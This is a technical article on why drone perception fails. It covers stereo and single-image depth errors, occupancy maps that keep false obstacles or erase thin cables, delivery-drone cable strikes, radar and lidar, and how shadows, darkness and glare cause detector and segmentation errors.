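Some pixels have no correct match because a close object, such as a tree trunk, hides a slightly different strip of the background from each lens. With the trunk at 4 m and a wall at 10 m, a strip 6 pixels wide appears in only one of the example camera's images. The left-right check is designed to reject this strip.

*Which Depth Estimator for Jetson AGX Orin?* (2026), a benchmark of distance estimation on a compact computer for robots, counted flying points at the edges between near and far surfaces in ten scenes. Flying points are distance estimates that fall in the empty space between the two surfaces. lib-SGM, a conventional stereo program, had the lowest share of any method, at 1.1% of its edge points. Networks working from a single image smoothed the jump in distance, and between 17% and 46% of their edge points were flying points.

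lib-SGM achieved this by leaving out doubtful pixels. It returned a distance for only 45% of the edge pixels. The benchmark counted a pixel as an edge pixel if the distances in the 17 by 17 pixels around it differed by a factor of at least 1.2. A branch a few pixels wide against a distant background therefore consists entirely of edge pixels, and a stereo system with similar checks may lose more than half of it. A network that smooths the edges may keep the branch but place parts of it at the wrong distance.

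### Distance from a single image

A single image does not determine how far away an object is, because a tree 5 m tall at 20 m looks the same size as a tree 10 m tall at 40 m. A neural network has to estimate distance from cues it learned from its training images, such as the usual size of a car, the finer texture of distant ground, or the way parallel lines converge.

In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) investigated which cues one network, MonoDepth, used after training on images taken from a car. They pasted vehicles into road images and varied the size and vertical position separately. When they changed only the size, the estimated distance stayed the same. When they changed only the position, the estimate changed roughly as it should. The network appeared to look for the point where an object touches the ground and to apply the rule

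Z = f·Y/y

where *Y* is the height of the camera above flat ground and *y* is how far below the horizon, in pixels, the contact point appears.

This rule suits a car better than a drone. It requires the camera's height and tilt, and the network corrected for only about 60 to 70% of a change in tilt. Suppose a drone is flying 3 m above the ground, 20 m from a wall, and its camera has a 400-pixel focal length. If the drone tilts its nose down by 3 degrees, the wall's base moves up in the image by 21 pixels. A network that corrects for 60% of this shift estimates the distance at about 23 m. Drones often tilt by much more than 3 degrees when they accelerate, although van Dijk and de Croon tested only small angles.

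In their experiments, MonoDepth also treated a pasted refrigerator and a pasted dog as flat road until the researchers added a shadow beneath them. It detected a plain black triangle as an obstacle and apparently judged its distance from its lowest point. A sharp shadow on a path can have a similar dark edge, so a network that works this way could mistake it for the foot of a solid object. The network may also miss a real object whose base blends into deep shade, because the object lacks the contrast the network relies on.

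The experiments do not show how often either error happens. The researchers did not test flat shadows on open ground. These are common in road images, so the network may have learned to ignore many of them. The researchers studied only one network and warned that others might behave differently.

### Why scale is uncertain from the air

Newer networks still struggle with absolute distance in aerial images. In *AerialMetric*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several on drone photographs whose true distances came from lidar or from three-dimensional models built from many overlapping images. They also flew a drone at heights of 80 and 120 m with two cameras at four angles, to separate the effects of height, tilt and field of view. The table gives the share of pixels whose estimated distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance when the networks had no information about the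 camera's lens. MoGe2-Aerial is the MoGe2 network further trained on the researchers' aerial images.

| Network | City | Buildings | Farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MoGe2 | 5.1% | 26.6% | 0.0% |
| UniDepthV2 | 34.1% | 35.0% | 57.9% |
| MoGe2-Aerial | 89.3% | 87.6% | 54.2% |

Many of the errors were very large. In one case, ZoeDepth estimated that a point 185 m away was only 2 m away. A drone that relied on such estimates would report obstacles where there were none. Giving MoGe2 the camera's focal length raised its score on buildings to 59.7%, so part of the error came from estimating the focal length incorrectly. Additional training on aerial images helped more. The retrained network still scored lowest over farmland, and Song and colleagues say this is probably because farmland has repetitive vegetation and lacks distinct structures.

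Networks can often recover the shape of a scene even when they get the scale wrong. *OrthoTrack* (2026) compared seven networks on images taken between 26 and 1,145 m above the ground. The best had an average relative error of 30%, and correcting the overall scale with the true distances reduced this to 1.4%. A drone in flight doesn't have the true distances, but it may have a measurement of its own height.

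*Self-Supervised Learning to Fly using Efficient Semantic Segmentation and Metric Depth Estimation* (Mocanu, Slusanschi and Leordeanu, 2025) uses the drone's height to set the scale of its depth images. The software finds the floor in the image, uses the drone's height and camera angle to calculate how far away the floor should be, and scales the whole depth image to match. The mean distance error was 14.4 cm in a 5 by 4 m test area with a flat floor and boxes wrapped in patterned paper. Outdoors, the method needs the correct ground height. If the software uses a height of 10 m when the drone is actually 7 m above a flat roof, it overestimates every distance by 43%, and a tree 14 m away appears to be 20 m away.

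The aerial tests also took place much higher than most flights among trees and walls. At a height of 3 m, a drone's images look more like the ground-level photographs the networks were trained on, so the errors may be smaller.

### Little evidence on lighting alone

Measuring how much shadow contributes to these errors requires photographing the same scene from the same positions in different light and comparing the distance estimates. Published tests of this kind on aerial images appear to be very rare. Song and colleagues varied the height, tilt and field of view but not the light. Du, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *UAVLight*, repeated the same drone views under changing natural light, but to evaluate three-dimensional reconstruction from many images, not obstacle detection in flight.

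*Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (Nugent, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest controlled experiment. It used computer-generated scenes, changed one property at a time, and measured how much the accuracy of nine depth-estimation networks fluctuated. Changing the number, strength, colour and type of lights produced an average instability score of 0.18, where lower is steadier. The score was 0.31 when the material of the main object changed, 0.35 when a cage of bars partly hid the object, and 0.55 when the focal length changed and the camera moved to match.

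This suggests that lighting may be a smaller problem for single-image networks than occlusion or an unfamiliar camera. But the scenes showed objects such as chairs and cacti from ordinary viewpoints. The researchers also adjusted the scale and offset of each estimate to match the true values before scoring it, which hides any error that shifts all distances together. They changed the lighting of the whole scene but did not test a hard shadow edge across flat ground, the case most relevant to a drone.

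A visible shadow near an error may not have caused it. In *Plausible Is Not Proven*, Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) examined the explanations that researchers attach to errors in single-image distance estimates, such as reflective surfaces, thin objects or the boundary of a nearer object, and noted that these labels are rarely tested. In their audit of eight networks, the boundary label agreed fairly well with independent annotations, but a simple check for a jump in distance did equally well. Most of the strongest network's boundary errors disappeared when the researchers allowed a displacement of 2 pixels. A displacement that small matters little for a wall, but for a thin branch it can determine whether the drone's path appears clear.

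### How a brief error becomes a lasting obstacle

An occupancy map keeps evidence from many depth images, each of which is replaced within a fraction of a second. For every measured distance, the software draws a line from the camera to the measured point. It raises the probability that the map cell at the end of the line is blocked and lowers it for the cells along the way, because the camera has apparently seen through them.

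Most systems store the probability *p* as its log-odds, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), so that they can combine evidence by addition. In an illustrative map, a new cell starts at L = 0, or 50%. Each hit adds 0.85, and each line passing through the cell subtracts 0.4. One hit raises the probability to 70%, and three raise it to 93%. The software also limits L, here to between −2 and 3.5, so that new evidence can eventually outweigh old evidence.

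Suppose a flare spot produces a false distance in five consecutive images, which takes 0.17 s at 30 images a second. The affected map cell reaches the log-odds cap of 3.5, a 97% probability of being occupied. Once the flare is gone, it takes nine images with a clear view through the cell, or 0.3 s, to bring that probability back below 50%.

The false obstacle lasts longer if those nine images never come. The drone may turn away from the cell, or it may keep the cell in view but get no distance for anything behind it. Stereo matching usually returns no distance for a clear sky, a blank wall or a very dark surface, and without a measured point beyond the cell, the software draws no line through the cell to clear it. A false obstacle in front of open sky can therefore stay in the map after the flare that caused it has passed. Some programs treat the sky as free space up to a certain range, which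 clears the cell but can also erase a real blank wall that returned no distance.

Errors in the drone's estimate of its own position affect the map in a similar way. If the estimate drifts by half a metre, the same wall appears in two places. In Mocanu and colleagues' laboratory, a drone set to hold its position over a bare floor drifted towards soft shadows until the researchers laid a patterned carpet. A map built during such a drift would contain false obstacles even if every depth image were accurate.

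### Filtering and thin objects

Developers can reduce false obstacles with a filter that requires repeated detections. The illustrative figures below assume that the filter accepts an obstacle only after it appears in three consecutive images, and that errors are independent from one image to the next.

| What the camera sees | Chance of a hit in one image | Chance of three hits in a row |
|---|---|---|
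| Random error in empty space | 5% | 0.01% |
| Thin cable | 40% | 6% |
| Wall | 95% | 86% |

The filter removes nearly all the random errors and keeps most of the wall, but it also rejects the cable most of the time. The drone has more chances to detect the cable as it gets closer, though by then it may be too late to stop. Glare errors are also less independent than assumed, because glare tends to affect several images in a row, so they can pass the filter more easily than the cable does.

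The occupancy map can delete a cable as well. At 5 m, a cell 20 cm wide covers about 16 by 16 pixels, or 256 in total, for a camera with a focal length of 400 pixels. A cable 1 cm thick occupies at most about 16 of them. The other 240 measure the background behind the cell, and each counts as evidence that the cell is free. The cable pixels add 13.6 to the log-odds that the cell is occupied and the background pixels subtract 96, so the cell is marked as free even though every measurement was correct.

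Some programs avoid this by updating each cell only once per image and letting a hit override any line that passes through the cell. This preserves the cable, but it also lets a single flying point override the lines that pass through its cell. Another option is to use smaller cells, which takes more memory and computing time because cells 5 cm wide are 64 times as numerous in the same volume.

### Space hidden behind obstacles

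The map also has to represent places the camera has not seen. A van 2 m wide at a distance of 5 m hides a strip 4 m wide at 10 m. A false obstacle of the same width at the same distance hides the same strip on the map, so one wrong measurement can also block part of the map behind it.

A map that stores only free and blocked cells has to mark the hidden strip as one or the other, which risks either a collision behind the van or a needless stop. A map with a separate unknown state lets the planner treat the strip according to the situation. For example, the planner may allow a path around the corner but limit the speed so that the drone can stop within the space it has already seen. It can also have the drone swing wide to look behind the van before committing to the path.

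This only works if the software distinguishes unknown cells from free ones at every step. If a stereo camera returns no distance for a dark doorway and the software records that area as free, nothing in the map will make the planner slow the drone.

### Documented false triggers

The best-documented field reports of false obstacles list causes but no numbers. DroneDeploy includes fog, dirty sensors and inconsistent lighting among the causes of false triggers, along with the sunlight, reflections and cloud shadows mentioned earlier. The company recommends cleaning the sensors, avoiding strong glare and flying in steady light. It also suggests climbing 10 to 20 feet (3 to 6 m) to make the sensors less likely to react.

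DroneDeploy's page does not explain how a cloud shadow triggers a warning. Stereo cameras should match the shadow's edge correctly between their two images, so a sudden loss of light or contrast is a more likely cause, but this is a guess without depth images from such a flight. DroneDeploy also says that the Mavic 3 Enterprise, a DJI drone, sometimes gives false warnings because of constraints in the software interface and the behaviour of DJI's firmware. A false warning under a passing cloud may therefore be unrelated to the cloud.

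DroneDeploy also acknowledges missed obstacles. Sparse or moving objects such as tree branches may not trigger the sensors in time.

### Wires

Cables are the hardest common obstacle for a camera to detect. The drone in the earlier example needs 13 m to stop from 10 m/s. At that distance, a cable 1 cm thick is only about 0.3 pixels wide in the image from a camera with a focal length of 400 pixels, so it changes the brightness of the pixels it crosses by only about a third of its contrast with the background. The cable may still be visible as a line against a bright sky, but it can disappear into the texture of trees.

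The cable fills a whole pixel only within 4 m. With the same delay and braking as before, the drone must fly no faster than 5 m/s to stop in that distance. A camera would need a focal length of 1,300 pixels for the cable to fill one pixel at 13 m, which means more pixels to process or a narrower view.

The direction of the cable also matters. Stereo cameras on drones usually sit side by side, so the software searches along a horizontal row. A horizontal cable looks the same at every position along that row, so the software cannot determine the disparity. Power and telephone lines are mostly close to horizontal. Two cameras mounted one above the other would measure the cable better, but they would have the same difficulty with vertical posts.

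Benchmarks may omit wires too. Song and colleagues discarded lidar points that differed by more than 1 m from a continuous surface model, to remove background points that showed through thin foreground objects. If the surface model lacks a wire, this rule also discards correct measurements of that wire. A network can then score well on those images without detecting any wires.

A drone's manufacturer may exclude wires from obstacle avoidance altogether, as Skydio does for the X10. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2026) lists an accident on 20 May 2026 in Sutton, south London, in which a DJI Mini 5 struck a high-voltage power line while surveying the lines. The pilot was flying by the drone's camera view and relying on automatic obstacle avoidance. According to the AAIB, the system is not designed to detect power lines, and the camera view did not give the pilot enough information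 to keep a safe distance. The entry is based largely on information from the pilot, and the AAIB does not vouch for its accuracy. Nothing in it suggests that poor light contributed.

### Two cable strikes by delivery drones

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone weighs just under 80 pounds (36 kg), far more than the small drones this article mainly covers, but it faces the same problem in people's gardens. At about 12:45 pm on 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, had just delivered a package when it clipped what Amazon described as a thin overhead internet cable, according to FOX Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* (2025). Video described in The Straits Times' *FAA probes Amazon after delivery drone snaps internet cable in Texas* shows one of the six propellers catching the line as the drone rises. The motors then shut down and the drone came down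 under control.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, opened an investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, declined to investigate and classed the strike as a "non-action event", according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

A year later, on 20 November 2026, another MK30 struck a fibre-optic cable after making a delivery to a house in Huntington Woods, near Detroit. WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable* describes the cable as thin. The customer told reporters that the drone was beneath the wire and rose into it. The drone lost a propeller and crashed onto a neighbour's garage, but no one was hurt. The FAA's preliminary report, quoted by Mint, states that the drone became entangled in power lines during take-off.

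The FAA has not published its findings on the cause of either strike, and the NTSB had not decided whether to investigate the second when the news reports appeared. The drone may have lacked an upward-pointing sensor, failed to detect the cable, or detected it and filtered it out, or its planner may have failed to act on a correct warning. The published accounts do not show which of these happened. The Waco strike happened in the middle of the day and the other at around 4:30 pm in November, but neither the FAA nor Amazon cited light as a cause in their statements.

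According to WSVN, Amazon says the MK30 can navigate around objects that satellite images may not show, such as clotheslines. A clothesline is about as thin as a cable, but it is usually below a drone descending to deliver, whereas both cables were above a drone that was climbing. Michael Healander, whose company Airspace Link helps coordinate drone traffic, including Amazon's, told WXYZ that some places are not mapped well enough and that more detection on the aircraft would probably help. He was giving an outside opinion about prevention, not reporting a finding about the crash.

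### Directions no sensor covers

Good distance estimates do not help if the drone moves in a direction its sensors do not cover. On the night of 5 March 2020, a DJI Matrice 210 probably hit a tree near Ludlow in England while flying sideways, about 590 m from its pilot. The AAIB (2020) concluded from the flight data that the drone struck the tree after the pilot commanded a roll to the right. Its obstacle avoidance could detect approaching objects only in front of the aircraft, so it could not have detected the tree even in daylight.

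Many newer drones have cameras on all sides, but coverage can still have gaps between the cameras' fields of view, behind the landing gear, or where a payload blocks the view. An occupancy map partly compensates by storing obstacles the drone saw before it turned, though it cannot include any that were never in view. A planner can avoid the problem by turning the drone to face its direction of travel, or by flying sideways only through space the cameras have already scanned.

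### Adding lidar or radar

Lidar does not need visible texture, avoids the errors of stereo matching, and has an error that grows far less with distance than stereo's. But it samples the scene along separate beams. Beams 2 degrees apart vertically are 45 cm apart at 13 m, so a horizontal cable can lie between two of them. As the drone moves, the beams shift and may hit the cable in some scans, which again raises the choice between filtering out isolated points and keeping them. Mandaokar and Rinner also note that lidar struggles in dense smoke and needs more computing power than radar.

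To test radar in poor visibility, Mandaokar and Rinner also swung balls towards their stationary drone 390 times: 150 in light, 150 in darkness and 90 in smoke. The balls were about 10, 20 and 30 cm across. The radar detected them in an average of 87% of cases in light, 91% in darkness and 80% in smoke, across distances from 1 to 5 m. The drone's ordinary camera did not capture the ball in darkness or smoke.

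The system issued an avoidance command in 89% of all throws. The rate was lowest for the smallest ball in smoke, at 70%, compared with 97% for the largest. Average position errors reached 0.93 m along one axis at some distances. This exceeded the 0.8 m clearance the drone had to keep, so the controller added a further metre to the sideways movement. All flights in darkness took place indoors with the largest ball, and the researchers did not fly in smoke because their position-measuring system failed there. They did not compare the system with lidar or camera-based avoidance.

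The results therefore support using radar to detect moving objects in poor visibility, but not to detect wires, walls or trees. The software deliberately discards anything moving over the ground at less than 1 m/s, including people walking slowly. Different software could keep stationary objects, but wires would still be hard to detect, because a smooth metal wire reflects radar strongly only when the beam meets it nearly at right angles, and a metal-free fibre-optic cable reflects little.

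Radar can also produce false obstacles. To a moving drone, a stationary wall appears to approach, so the software has to subtract the drone's own motion to recognise the wall as stationary. Mandaokar and Rinner calculate that if the software corrected only for the drone's heading and ignored a 45-degree tilt, stationary objects would appear to move at up to 1.5 m/s during flight at 5 m/s, which is fast enough to pass the filter. Their drone took its speed from GPS outdoors. A drone that gets its speed from visual-inertial odometry could still report false radar obstacles in the dark if the darkness spoiled its motion estimate.

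## How image recognition mislabels shadows, people and landing markers

A drone that searches for a missing person or chooses a place to land needs software that labels what its camera records, because distance estimates only locate surfaces. This software can mislabel an object even when every distance estimate is correct.

### From pixels to labels

Most detectors begin by passing small grids of numbers, called filters, over the image. Each filter multiplies the pixel values under it by its own numbers and adds up the results, so it responds strongly to one pattern, such as a vertical edge or a patch of green. Later layers of the network apply more filters to these responses to detect combinations of patterns, such as a wheel or a head above shoulders. The filters are learned during training, when software compares the network's output with the correct labels and adjusts the filters in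 small steps to reduce the error. The network can therefore learn any pattern that helped to separate the categories in the training images, including shadows and surroundings.

The detector then scores how well the contents of many possible rectangles match each category. Several overlapping rectangles usually score highly for the same object, so many detectors keep the one with the highest score and delete the others. In a crowd, this step can delete the rectangle around a person who stands close to someone else.

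A segmentation network labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, which helps a drone find a patch of grass large enough to land on. For each pixel, it calculates a raw score *z* for every category and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here *p_k* is the share for category *k*, and the sum runs over all categories. If a pixel scores 2.0 for paving, 1.5 for gravel and 0.5 for grass, the shares are 55%, 33% and 12%, and the network labels the pixel as paving. If the pixel actually belongs to a pond and the network has no category for water, the shares still add up to 100%, and the network still labels the pixel as paving.

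### Confidence scores and thresholds

A detector's confidence score usually comes from a similar calculation and lies between 0 and 1. It can be used to rank one network's detections, but it is not necessarily the probability that a detection is correct. Fewer than 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 may be correct, and the share can fall further at dusk if the training images were taken on sunny days.

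Scores from different networks are not comparable either. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors on aerial search-and-rescue photographs and chose for each the threshold, or minimum score, that best balanced precision and recall. On one set of wilderness photographs, the threshold was 0.45 for YOLOv11, 0.65 for RT-DETR and 0.99 for Faster R-CNN.

The table shows the effect of changing the threshold for an invented test set with 100 real obstacles.

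| Threshold | Obstacles found | Obstacles missed | False obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 62 | 38 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 81 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 93 | 7 | 95 |

Lowering the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 finds 12 more obstacles but adds 75 false ones. A search team reviewing images on the ground may accept this because each false detection takes only a few seconds to rule out, but a delivery drone that stops for every false obstacle may never reach its destination.

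*Learning What's Above and What's Below* (de Croon and De Wagter, 2018) describes an early experiment that shows the same tradeoff with real images. The researchers trained software to judge whether each pixel lay above or below the horizon. An obstacle at the drone's height extends across the horizon, so its colours and textures occur on both sides and the software is uncertain about them. Pixels were marked as obstacles when this uncertainty exceeded a threshold. At the threshold the researchers chose, the software found 90% of the obstacle pixels in office images but also marked 18% of the floor pixels. A filter that deleted isolated pixels then removed most of the false ones. In road images taken from a car, shade raised the uncertainty and produced false obstacles. The researchers expected more complex software to handle shade better.

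### What a shadow changes

A cast shadow removes direct sunlight from a surface and leaves the weaker, bluer light of the sky. Lu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *AeroDeshadow*, describe the change in each colour channel as

I_s = w·I_l + b

where *I_l* is the pixel value in sunlight, *I_s* the value in shadow, *w* a scaling factor and *b* a shift. They estimate *w* by comparing the spread of pixel values in the shadow with the spread in the sunlit area beside it, so *w* also shows how much contrast remains. In their real overhead photographs, shadowed areas had on average 37% of the brightness of the neighbouring sunlit ground.

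Suppose shade multiplies each pixel's brightness by 0.37. A grey path with a value of 120 in the sun drops to 44 in the shade. A black car in full sun may have the same value, so brightness alone no longer separates the shaded path from a dark object. A coat 30 units brighter than the path in sunlight is only 11 units brighter in the shade, which makes the person wearing it harder to find.

In aerial mapping, shadows are associated with both missed objects and wrong labels. *Feature-Augmented Deep Networks for Multiscale Building Segmentation* (2025) reports that its network missed an unusually large share of building pixels in images of Chicago and Kitsap. In most of those images, many building pixels were in shadow. *Recognition of Urbanized Areas in UAV-Derived Very-High-Resolution Visible-Light Imagery* (2026) describes a comparison of drone images in which bare soil and dead plant matter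 in shadow were classified as living vegetation. The error occurred with both ordinary colour images and multispectral ones, which record additional bands of light.

Shadows also add edges. The sun appears about half a degree wide, so a branch's shadow falling 10 m away has a blurred border about 9 cm wide, while a low kerb's shadow has a sharp edge. A shadow can make a detector draw one box around two hikers or split one object into two. If a pole's shadow 4 pixels wide crosses the middle of a car that measures 100 by 50 pixels, the detector may draw a box around each half. Each box covers only 48% of the car, which is below the usual overlap limit of 50%, so a tester counts two false detections and one missed car.

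From directly above, a drone's camera captures little more than a standing person's head and shoulders, while the person's shadow may show a full outline with arms and legs. A network that learned people's shapes from street-level photographs could therefore identify the shadow as a person more readily than the actual person.

Long shadows are also hard to outline. *ShadeBench* (2026) tested segmentation networks on shade cast by buildings at 6 am, noon and 6 pm and found that accuracy fell when the sun was low, particularly in satellite images. Drone images are much more detailed than satellite images, so the drop in accuracy may be larger or smaller for drones.

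### Roofs and water taken for landing sites

An early test of landing-site recognition in drones found larger problems than tree shadows, an obvious possible cause of error. In *Image Segmentation to Identify Safe Landing Zones for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Kinahan and Smeaton (2021) trained a segmentation network on 400 photographs taken from 5 to 30 m above the ground, then ran it on 32 landing videos recorded from a drone video game.

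The network did well in park scenes containing tree shadows, which the researchers described as easy to misclassify. It did worst in a Wild West town, where it labelled flat roofs and the tops of moving trains as safe. The town's dusty, brushy ground cover was also absent from the training photographs. The seaside was the second-worst setting, because smooth water resembled smooth land. Errors there fell as the drone descended and the game began to draw ripples.

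Adding categories helped a little. When the researchers gave roofs and water their own labels instead of including them in "other", the overlap between predicted and true areas rose from 0.72 to 0.75 for grass and from 0.65 to 0.70 for paving. The overlap for water was only 0.22.

The study therefore provides little evidence that shadows caused the errors. It also provides little evidence about real light, since a game only approximates shadows and water. Later work found a related confusion in real drone images. In one example from *Feature-Augmented Deep Networks*, the network labelled more than 30% of the water pixels as buildings, with the errors in bright areas of saturation or sun glint.

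### A simulated search for landing failures

Many delivery drones and charging stations use a printed marker to show the exact landing spot. A common type, the ArUco marker, is a black-and-white square whose inner pattern encodes a number. *GARL* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that searches a simulator for situations where a drone fails to land safely on such a marker.

The method uses two kinds of search. A genetic algorithm chooses the weather, the sun's position, the marker's location, and the types, speeds and starting points of people, dogs and birds. After each batch of tests, it recombines and alters the scenarios that led to long landings or large landing errors, and favours those that differ from the rest. During each flight, a second program moves the people and animals every half second. It learned by trial and error, with rewards for hiding the marker from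 the camera and for colliding with the drone.

The researchers tested three landing systems on two simulated sites, a basketball court and a lawn. The first used conventional marker-detection software, and the second replaced it with a neural network called TPHYolo. The third and most advanced added a planner that uses depth images to avoid obstacles. Each search ran 400 tests. A test counted as a failure if the drone hit something or landed more than 1.5 m from the centre of the marker. The marker was 1.5 m wide, so a drone could land off the marker, 1 m from its centre, and still pass.

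| Landing system | Failures on the court | Failures on the lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional detection | 71.5% | 42.8% |
| Neural network | 31.0% | 38.3% |
| Neural network and planner | 20.6% | 17.1% |

The neural network helped most on the court, where white lines, red areas and tree roots could be mistaken for a marker. On the plain green lawn, most failures were collisions, so better recognition made little difference until the researchers added the planner.

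Liang and colleagues watched the recordings and sorted the failures into five types, though the main paper gives no count for each:

- The drone landed in the wrong place after a false detection. In one case the cause was probably a reflection on the ground, and in another the network accepted a marker with the wrong number.
- The drone did not land because it failed to detect the marker, for example when a white object partly covered it in fog.
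- The drone hit a fixed object, such as a branch beside the marker.
- The drone hit a moving object, such as a dog that barely showed up in the depth data.
- The planner crashed after something moved underneath the descending drone.

The failure rates do not predict how often an ordinary landing would fail, because they come from a search for difficult cases. With randomly chosen scenarios, the most advanced system failed in 9.4% of tests on the court and 8.5% on the lawn. Random testing needed 205 flights on the court to find ten failures, compared with 42 for GARL. Only the methods that used the pretrained program to move people and animals found the dog collisions and the planner crash.

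The researchers then tried to reproduce the failures using a real drone flying at a height of 5 m and a marker 0.75 m wide. On a sunny lakeside lawn, the detector found the marker but lost it once a branch partly covered it. In another test, it labelled a person in a black hoodie as the marker. The drone's program would start landing after five seconds of continuous detection with a score above 0.7, but the paper does not describe the drone descending towards the person.

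In the remaining tests, the drone hovered while the researchers recorded what its software planned. A ball rolling through the view did not appear in the depth image, and a chair pushed quickly under the drone caused the planner to stop with an error. For safety reasons, the researchers did not reproduce the collisions with branches.

None of these tests isolated the effect of shadow, although the simulator could place the marker in shade or glare. The hoodie case suggests a simple safeguard in which the drone uses the neural network to find the marker from a distance, then requires conventional software to read the marker's number before the final descent. This would prevent some wrong landings, because a hoodie has no readable number, but it would also cause more aborted landings, because a branch may hide the number on a real marker.

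These rates are for 2023 systems, and detectors have changed since. The newer tests below mostly cover people and vehicles, so they do not show whether marker detection has become more reliable.

### Three causes of a wrong label

An image may not contain enough information to identify an object. If noise hides a person in deep shade, no amount of training can reliably restore the outline. The drone needs more light, a longer exposure, a closer view or another sensor.

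In other cases the person is visible, but the detector misses them because its training images contained few people in such light. The remedy is to add more images of people in that light. Running a second detector on the same image is a quick check, because a correct detection by any software proves that the image contains enough information to find the person.

A network may also rely on the background. If most boats in the training images float on water, the network may miss a boat on a trailer, even in good light. More pictures of floating boats would strengthen this reliance, so the developer needs pictures of boats on land and of water without boats. For a landing system, the training images should include tree shadows on empty grass, so that the network does not learn to treat every dark patch as a tree. Pasting the same object into different scenes shows how much the label depends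 on the surroundings. MonoDepth, for example, did not register a pasted dog until it had a shadow.

### Detectors in darkness and glare

Vinaykumar and Kamasani measured how far detection falls as an image darkens. They reduced the simulated light in daylight photographs, added noise and a blue tint, and kept each detector's threshold at its daylight setting. The table gives the share of people the detectors found in drone images of actors playing lost or injured people.

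| Detector | Original image | 1.6 stops darker | 2.9 stops darker | 4.5 stops darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 87.9% | 41.9% | 7.7% | 0% |
| RT-DETR | 88.8% | 26.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| YOLOv11 | 89.1% | 18.4% | 0.7% | 0% |

A lower threshold would not have fixed the results at 4.5 stops, because a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds was also close to zero. But missing information was not the only cause of the failures, since at the milder level of 1.6 stops, Faster R-CNN still found 45% of the people in the separate wilderness photographs while RT-DETR found none.

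The simulation may be harsher than a real dusk because the test images stayed dark, whereas a camera normally raises its exposure or gain as the light fades. Vinaykumar and Kamasani have not yet separated the effects of brightness and noise.

They also ran YOLOv11 on 300 real images taken over cities at dusk or night, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them. The people and streets differed from those in the training images, and there was no daytime comparison, so it is unclear how much of this result was due to darkness.

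Bright light instead causes false detections. Under strong simulated sun glint, Faster R-CNN still found 63% of the people in the rescue scenes, but its false detections rose from 33 to 655. Loss of contrast does not explain every failure. Simulated smoke and dust reduced contrast by almost the same amount, yet YOLOv11 found 39% of the people through smoke and 6% through dust. The dust was brown and grainy, but the experiment does not show which property mattered.

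### Adding dark and shadowed training images

If the detectors fail because the light is unfamiliar, training them on images with similar light should help. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained the three detectors with an extra copy of each image, darkened by 1.6 or 2.9 stops. After retraining, YOLOv11 found 19% of the people at 4.5 stops, a level of darkening not included in the training images. Faster R-CNN found 12% and RT-DETR 6%.

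Retraining also changed the average share of people found under the 24 other simulated conditions, such as smoke and blur. It rose by 3.7 percentage points for Faster R-CNN but fell by 1.9 for YOLOv11 and 4.3 for RT-DETR. RT-DETR also lost 3.0 points on unaltered daylight images. On the real night images, YOLOv11 found 4 people, up from 2 before retraining. Training on artificially darkened copies therefore helped little with real night scenes, and a team planning night searches needs real night images for both training and testing.

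*ShadowCast* (2026) applies the same idea to shadows by adding artificial ones to the training images of a segmentation network. Its researchers then compared accuracy inside and outside real shadows. None of their three test datasets marked shadows, so they traced them by hand in ten images from each. Separate scores are valuable because better accuracy in shade can raise the overall average even when accuracy in sunlight falls.

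### Brightening images and removing shadows

Enhancement software is designed to restore dark images before they reach the detector. *Bridge Damage Detection from Low-Light UAV Imagery via Degradation-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Enhancement* (2026) tested this on real night images of bridges with an unchanged YOLOv11 detector. The average precision for eight kinds of damage, such as holes and seepage, rose from 0.123 to 0.252. The gain shows that the dark images held information the detector could not use without enhancement, but the score remained low.

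These figures cover only night images. In daylight, the same processing could wash out bright surfaces or change colours the detector relies on. A drone can avoid this by enhancing images only when the measured light falls below a set level, provided developers also test images near that level.

Older shadow-removal methods often brighten the whole shadow by the same factor, which can overexpose its centre or leave a visible border. Lu and colleagues restore the dark core and the blurred edge separately. They trained their network on 2,000 pairs of overhead images, with and without an artificial shadow, because real pairs taken in otherwise identical conditions are nearly impossible to get. On 260 further pairs, their method's average pixel error inside the shadows was 11.4, compared with 12.9 for the best competing method.

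A smaller pixel error does not guarantee fewer recognition errors. A restored image can look natural and still contain invented texture where there was a small object. The method also needs a shadow map as input. On a drone, other software would have to supply this map, and that software could confuse a black car with a shadow, as a detector can. Lu and colleagues used images in which each original pixel covered 30 cm of ground, which is too coarse to show most details of a person.

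### Thermal images

*UAVD-Mamba* (2025) reports that colour images lose much of their information at night and thermal infrared images lose texture, so a detector that uses either alone can produce false detections or wrong categories. Its detector combines both and reached an average precision of 98.6% for cars but only 66.1% for vans, which suggests that vehicles of similar shape remain hard to tell apart.

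*Lights Out* (2026) trained a thermal segmentation network with help from one that used colour images. The thermal network was less accurate overall but preserved the main categories of paved surfaces, vegetation and buildings, which made up more than 90% of the thermal pixels. This may be enough to recognise a road at night, but it is little evidence that the network can detect small obstacles, which occupy too few pixels to affect such a figure.

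### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and replies in words. An operator could ask one whether a dark shape is a person or a shadow, without training a detector for that task. *Drone-PUR* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 general-purpose models on about 18,400 multiple-choice questions about drone images. The best, Gemini-3.5-flash, answered 66.1% correctly. Guessing would give 26.4%, and three of the models averaged 30.2% when given only the questions.

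| Task | Guessing | Best of 22 models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a marked object | 25% | 93.7% | 98.2% |
| Count objects | 25% | 39.1% | not given |
| Judge directions and positions | 25% | 36.4% | 95.6% |
| Combine colour and thermal images | 20% | 69.0% | 92.4% |
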